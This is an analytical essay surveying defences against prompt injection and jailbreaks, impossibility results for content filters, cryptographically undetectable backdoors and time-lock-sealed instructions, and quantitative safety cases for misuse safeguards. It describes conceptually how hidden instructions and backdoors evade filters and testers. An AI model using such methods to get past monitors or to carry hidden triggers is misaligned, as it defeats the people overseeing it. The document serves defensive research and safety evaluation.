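The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that perturbs several copies of a prompt and combines the results. According to the survey, provable defences of this kind often add computation and reduce utility.

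Recent guarantees against prompt injection tend to concern the software around the model. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses cryptography to record where each prompt came from and to reveal tampering, and proves four theorems about the resulting policies. A valid record shows who supplied a text, but not whether the model will follow an instruction in it. Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting every attack with no false positives, but they ran the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for a security company.

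*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) places a checker written in ordinary code between the model and its tools. If the checker is correct and can't be bypassed, no model output can cause an action the checker denies. Like CaMeL's guarantee, this one doesn't prevent harm done through permitted actions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists a practical language model that provably separates instructions from data as an open research problem. Even such a model wouldn't be a complete solution, because planted data could supply a wrong value, such as a false account number, to an action the user requested.

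### Do shared embeddings rule out perfect separation?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that an ordinary transformer cannot guarantee perfect separation of instructions and data. Its criterion, semantic-faithful control, requires that a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or call a tool, depend on what an untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded.

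Their argument begins with the difficulty of recovering a text's source. The same word has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess about the source of an internal representation is wrong with probability

$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\text{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. A distance of 0.9 would mean 5% of guesses were wrong. With three tokenisers, between 62% and 82% of the vocabulary in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages.

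That overlap shows only that a single word is poor evidence of its source. The whole prompt contains more information. If the application removes every reserved marker from untrusted data, as StruQ does, a simple program can read the combined text and tell exactly where the data begins, though the model may still ignore the markers.

Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap in the model's later layers. They support this with measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, in which the gap between the average activations for system prompts and for user messages was widest at layer 8 and then narrowed. Their statistic measures how different two distributions are but can't show whether they overlap.

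The next premise, that untrusted text influences the activations behind the model's decisions, is sound, since a model has to use a text to summarise it. But a text can influence those activations without making the model obey it.

The last premise is that training can cover only finitely many of the countless ways to encode the same content, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the model does fail on some other encoding, as the proof concludes. A network trained to recognise positive numbers from a few hundred examples could classify every other number correctly, and a separate proof about its weights might confirm this.

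The required property is also stricter than resistance to prompt injection. A model that can interpret a request in English but not in an obscure encoding may call a tool in one case and not in the other, which violates semantic-faithful control even without an attack. In a small experiment by Pant and colleagues, two models refused the harmful request under all five types of attack, and only the wording and length of their answers changed.

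The argument establishes that success on training examples can't by itself certify a model such as SecAlign. It gives no estimate of how often the model fails. Pant and colleagues themselves reject the conclusion that all defences are futile.

They exclude some designs from the theorem, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention masks that block untrusted text completely, and external policy checks. They also treat ASIDE as an example of the separation they recommend. The gates in Heads of Security fall partly outside the theorem because an attacker can't forge their labels. But the gates that Shilov and colleagues train never close completely, so untrusted text still reaches the model's decisions. In both ASIDE and the gated model, what the model does with that text depends on training. A design that doesn't meet the theorem's premises can therefore still be vulnerable,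 as the attacks on both designs showed.

Bhattarai and Vu give a similar theorem but only sketch its proof. According to the theorem, if a system learns to separate commands from data by their content alone, some attack text will succeed "with non-zero probability". This is a weak claim because a language model that samples tokens from its full probability distribution gives every possible output a probability above zero, even when there is no attack. The theorem doesn't establish whether an attack's chance of success is one in ten or one in a trillion, which matters for security.

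### Can a filter judge meaning?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a separate argument about filters that judge what a text means or what a program does. It starts from Rice's theorem, which says that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a program might do a long calculation and cause harm only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can always do this.

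The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so it doesn't strictly apply in practice, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A cautious filter, like CaMeLoT's plan checker, can approve the programs it can prove harmless and reject all others. This can guarantee that every approved program is harmless, but it produces false positives.

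Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result for texts of limited length. They assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that a disguised copy of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can undo the disguise. For any allowed text $a$ and any forbidden text $b$, some reversible transformation turns $b$ into $a$. A filter given only $a$ can't rule out that it is a disguised copy of $b$, so it would have to forbid $a$ too. The only consistent rules are therefore to allow every text or to forbid every text.

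The assumption about transformations is very strong. A rule that turns dangerous instructions into one particular poem would have to pair the two, so it would already contain the instructions. A user who doesn't know the answer in advance needs a general-purpose disguise, which a filter may be able to recognise or refuse to pass. The model also has to apply the disguise without mistakes, and attacks of this general type made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate.

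The theorem also assumes that the filter sees only the output. An exchange classifier reads the user's request as well, including any description of the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues answer that this description can itself be a program whose effect is undecidable, but a cautious filter can again reject anything it can't interpret.

A user can assemble something forbidden from pieces that are each allowed, so one recommendation is to treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

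### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Its main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a long calculation that extra processors can't shorten.

One kind of puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, and after each step keeps only the remainder on division by 55. The sequence begins 4, 16, 36, 31 and ends at 16. Someone who knows only the number 55 has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's creator knows that $55=5\times11$ and can use these factors to work out that $2^{1,024}$, the result of ten squarings, leaves the same remainder as $2^{24}$. Real puzzles use a number too large for anyone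 else to factor and a far longer chain of squarings.

Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can put an instruction inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hide the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones, but the model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction.

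The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one. Its assumption about speed also fits practice, because developers want filters to use much less compute than the model. The proof's weak point is the model. The theorem establishes that filtering fails for some model, and the proof constructs one that finds and follows sealed instructions. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that Claude or GPT behaves like the constructed model.

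The theorem covers only filters outside the model. A probe on the model's activations can use the results of the model's long calculation, so its small size doesn't limit it in the same way as an external filter's. The theorem neither rules out such a probe nor shows that one would work.

A second theorem covers output filters, which check the model's answers, even when they have more computing power than the model. Here the harm is also sealed inside a puzzle, so no efficient filter can recognise it. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a novice have to be readable, so the theorem probably matters less for such instructions than for, say, a business plan whose harmful effects are hard to foresee.

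### Undetectable backdoors

Ball and colleagues show that an attacker who shares a secret with the model can hide instructions even from prompt filters with as much computing power as the model. Such a model has a backdoor, a hidden way to change its behaviour. Goldwasser, a co-author, had studied backdoors with Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

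"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a company that pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like an honestly trained one. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. For comparison, a single guess at a 128-bit secret has about a 1 in $3\times10^{38}$ chance of being right, so no realistic number of clean tests would be evidence against such a backdoor.

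A tester with white-box access might find the signature check in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also construct backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, stay hidden from anyone who can inspect the weights and the training data. They prove this for a simple training method based on random features, which is very different from how developers train large transformers.

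These results assume that someone planted the backdoor deliberately, so they don't show that honest training produces hidden weaknesses of the same kind. They matter for a company that uses weights from a supplier it doesn't trust, because black-box testing can't show that such a model has no backdoor. They are also consistent with proofs that cover every input in a set. A valid proof would rule out a backdoor within its set, so no such proof can exist for a set that includes inputs where the trigger works.

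### Imperfect defences and useless ones

A theorem that no perfect defence exists applies equally to a defence that fails on half of all attempts and to one that fails on one in a million. If attempts are independent and a provider closes an account after 1,000 failed attacks, an attacker would almost certainly defeat the first defence but would have only about a 0.1% chance of defeating the second.

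Encryption is imperfect in the same sense, because anyone might guess the key. People trust it because the best known attacks would take more computation than anyone could carry out, and decades of public effort have found no shortcut. Learned defences have no comparable record. The white-box attack on Heads of Security needed only minutes of computation per case, and a better attack might need far less. A theorem could support similar trust only if it set a minimum on the computation an attack requires, and none of the results above does so for a language model in use.

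## Safety cases: arguing that a safeguard is strong enough

Without such a theorem, a developer who wants to release a model has to argue from tests and judgement. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can check it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for a chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that runs on the same model and can make payments.

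The simplest safety case is that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. Once it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the remaining risk low.

### An example case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily retraining on newly found jailbreaks.

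The top-level claim is that, with these safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a stated threshold. The table lists the main claims that support it, and the last column shows what would invalidate each one.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known path | Experts' reading of capability tests | A new capability opens another path |
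| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement | Novices can manage with easier requests |
| Testers are at least as capable as novices | Hiring and pay | Novices obtain better methods than the testers had |
| The calculation doesn't understate the risk | Expert judgement | A wrong estimate of attempts, damage or effort |
| The developer corrects a growing risk within a month | Written policy | No fix works, and the developer leaves access open |
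| The safeguards stay on | Written policy, and no outsider seems likely to remove them | Someone switches them off |

The top claim is true only if all six of these are. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 74%. Even the last one can fail, as it did when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors. Much of the evidence is also expert judgement, and a safety case can show where it relies on that judgement but can't replace it with measurement.

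### How testers measure effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering the help a novice would need. Testers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. They may reword or split a request, start with the easiest, and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks for sale. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests answered against time spent.

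Bans and retraining need separate treatment. A developer that kept banning its testers would learn little about the other safeguards. In the main test, testers therefore keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned. For each of these bans, the developer adds the time a novice would need to get a new account, which a second team measures.

If the safeguards were retrained only once a day, a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next update. A real novice has other work to do and benefits from only a few answers a day. The developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first.

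Real attackers may be better than the testers. Clymer and colleagues reply that the testers only have to outperform individual novices. They propose hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them for success, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. This is reasonable for a novice who works alone, but a novice can also copy an expert's method. Outside experts found several universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's classifier systems after bounty participants had found none. Testing therefore has to continue after release and include watching for methods that other people publish or sell.

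### From effort to risk

The next step is to work out how many novices the extra effort would stop. Let $a$ be the number of serious attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected yearly damage is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this twice, with $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance of success without the assistant, and with $p_{\text{post}}$, the chance with the guarded assistant. (The paper prints the unguarded assistant's curve in the first calculation, apparently by mistake.) The difference, $R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$, is the uplift, or added risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly define harmful capability uplift as what a model adds beyond conventional tools, and argue for measuring it in studies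 with human participants.

The testers' results determine $p_{\text{post}}$. Suppose a user of the unguarded assistant makes $Q$ useful requests per day, and defeating the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ days in total. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with the unguarded assistant. The novice makes the same progress as before but takes longer.

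These numbers are illustrative. There are 50 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The chance of success rises in proportion to the days worked, reaching 0.1% after 100 days without the assistant and 1% with the unguarded assistant. Novices make one useful request a day. The developer's threshold is $100 million of added damage per year.

Testers need three days to get a request answered, and bans add a fourth. Each useful day of work now takes five days, so 100 days yield 20 answers and a 0.2% chance of success. The added damage is

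$$50\times(0.002-0.001)\times\$1\text{ billion}=\$50\text{ million},$$

which is half the threshold. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong.

| Time needed to defeat the safeguards | Answers in 100 days | Chance of success | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 100 | 1% | $450 million |
| 0.4 days per request | 71 | 0.71% | $307 million |
| 4 days per request (testers' estimate) | 20 | 0.2% | $50 million |
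| 40 days per request | 2 | 0.1% | $0 |
| 40 days once, for a universal jailbreak | 60 | 0.6% | $250 million |

If the testers overestimated the effort by a factor of ten, the true added damage is $307 million, three times the threshold. In that case, the safeguards remove 32% of the added risk, while the developer believed they removed 89%. If the true effort is ten times the estimate, the novice does better without the assistant, and the added damage is zero.

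The threshold corresponds to about 2.3 days per request, so an estimate of four days leaves little room for error. An estimate of 40 days could be ten times too high and the risk would still be acceptable. The last row shows why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that takes 40 days to find is worse than a series of narrow ones that take four days each, because once it is found, every later request takes no further work.

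Errors of this size are plausible, since an estimate based on the wrong requests or the wrong product could easily be off by a factor of ten. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, one of the example's co-authors, said his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others, and that some types of request took only around ten minutes.

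The other inputs also affect the result. If there were twice as many attempts and each success did twice the damage, the $50 million would become $200 million with the same safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, but they think a developer can choose cautious values.

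### When a new jailbreak appears overnight

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, getting past the safeguards takes almost no effort for anyone. In the illustration, the added damage would rise from $50 million to $450 million a year. An estimate made before release can't rule this out, so the imaginary developer keeps testing and recalculating the risk. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

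Whether a month is fast enough depends on how long the harm takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, with novices at different stages of their attempts. Because the novices still needed time to use the assistant's help, the yearly rate of harm took three months to pass the threshold. That figure comes from example settings, so a real developer would have to justify its own.

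This reply works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm, or when the harm follows within days. A developer can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it first has to know about the jailbreak.

### What the UK guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps, which the example case follows:

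1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or reviewing the developer's.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

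The AI Security Institute also recommends giving the written justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. It doesn't set a pass mark. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example case, which several of its staff co-wrote, as one way to connect test results to a threshold. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of similar guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

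### How OpenAI argued for GPT-5.6

Developers usually publish their evidence in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI claims that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe biological, chemical and cyber harm. It argues that such harm takes many steps, so an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

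| What OpenAI needs to show | Evidence in the card | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors catch dangerous exchanges | They flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cyber ones in a difficult test set | OpenAI |
| The model refuses severe biology requests | Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, against 95.8% for GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search; fixes cut the best attack's success from 10.0% to 0% | OpenAI |
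| | More than a month of attacks, with fixes for all findings before launch | Four private organisations |
| | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| The model resists prompt injection | Tests with known attacks and GPT-Red | OpenAI |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An internal report | OpenAI |

The fall from 10.0% to 0% was measured on one known attack. The UK institute's finding is more informative and counts against the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Its jailbreaks kept working throughout long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model as capable as before, so the attacker didn't have to defeat the safeguards again at each step. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The institute had also found a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5, according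 to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI's best reply is that the outside testers had unusual advantages. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they worked, and the UK institute also had the exact wording of the policy. A real attacker has none of these advantages and risks losing their account. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer a real attack would take. In the illustrative calculation, if a universal jailbreak took one day to find, the safeguards would reduce the added damage only from $450 million to $445 million.

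There is less outside evidence on biology than on cyber. The private testers' criteria covered biology, but the institute's reported jailbreaks all involved cyber. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when it ran without the surrounding safeguards. The safety case for biology therefore depends heavily on the monitors, whose published scores come from OpenAI.

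A single verdict for the whole model family also hides differences between the models. Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's activations, while Luna doesn't. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, because the safeguards can differ. Updates raise the same problem. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna with the same set of safeguards, although activation classifiers need separate tuning for each model.

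The card covers much of what the UK guidance recommends, but OpenAI based its final decision on the internal report and published only a summary. Outsiders can learn a lot about the tests, but they can't check the conclusion because OpenAI didn't publish a numerical threshold or a calculation that leads from the tests to the decision.

### Prompt injection needs a different calculation

The effort model doesn't fit prompt injection well. The attacker may not have an account to lose, and one planted instruction can reach many agents with almost no extra effort. A single successful injection can also be enough to cause the harm. The developer needs to estimate how often agents will meet an injection, how often they will follow it, and how much damage their permissions allow.

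Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a company's agents read a million injections a year and follow 0.05% of them, and that the company loses $200 each time. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the true success rate is ten times higher, the expected loss is also ten times higher, at $1 million. A fixed limit of $20 per payment would bring it back to $100,000, provided each successful injection could trigger only one payment. The safety case could then rely partly on a rule that doesn't depend on the model.

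OpenAI's evidence on injection for GPT-5.6 came from its own tests, while the outside testers described in the card looked for jailbreaks. Luna resisted most of the known attacks in OpenAI's tests but did much worse on a different benchmark against an attacker that Shilov and colleagues later trained on Luna. A safety case that treated OpenAI's July scores as the failure rate would have needed revising in October.

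### Who sets the threshold

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to set a lenient threshold. Clymer and colleagues convert the risk levels in the developer's own safety framework into numbers. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The main reply to this objection is that outsiders can at least dispute an explicit number, though they can do so only if the developer publishes it.

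The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If the baseline included a rival's poorly guarded model that already gave the novice in the illustration a 0.2% chance of success, the guarded assistant would add no risk, and its developer could pass with weak safeguards. Every developer could make the same argument about the others while the total risk stayed high.

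The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this question. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the export controls narrow and non-universal, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and The Decoder reports that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. The exploit therefore added almost no risk beyond what other available models already posed.

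Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are scored on how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. A shared scale would make developers' judgements easier to compare, but someone would still have to score each jailbreak.

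Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers shouldn't handle jailbreak reports alone, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the process firsthand but has a professional interest in outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would receive reports, grade them by a published standard, give developers time to fix the problem, and then publish the number of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. Outsiders could use those figures to check a developer's estimate of effort and its promise to respond within a month.
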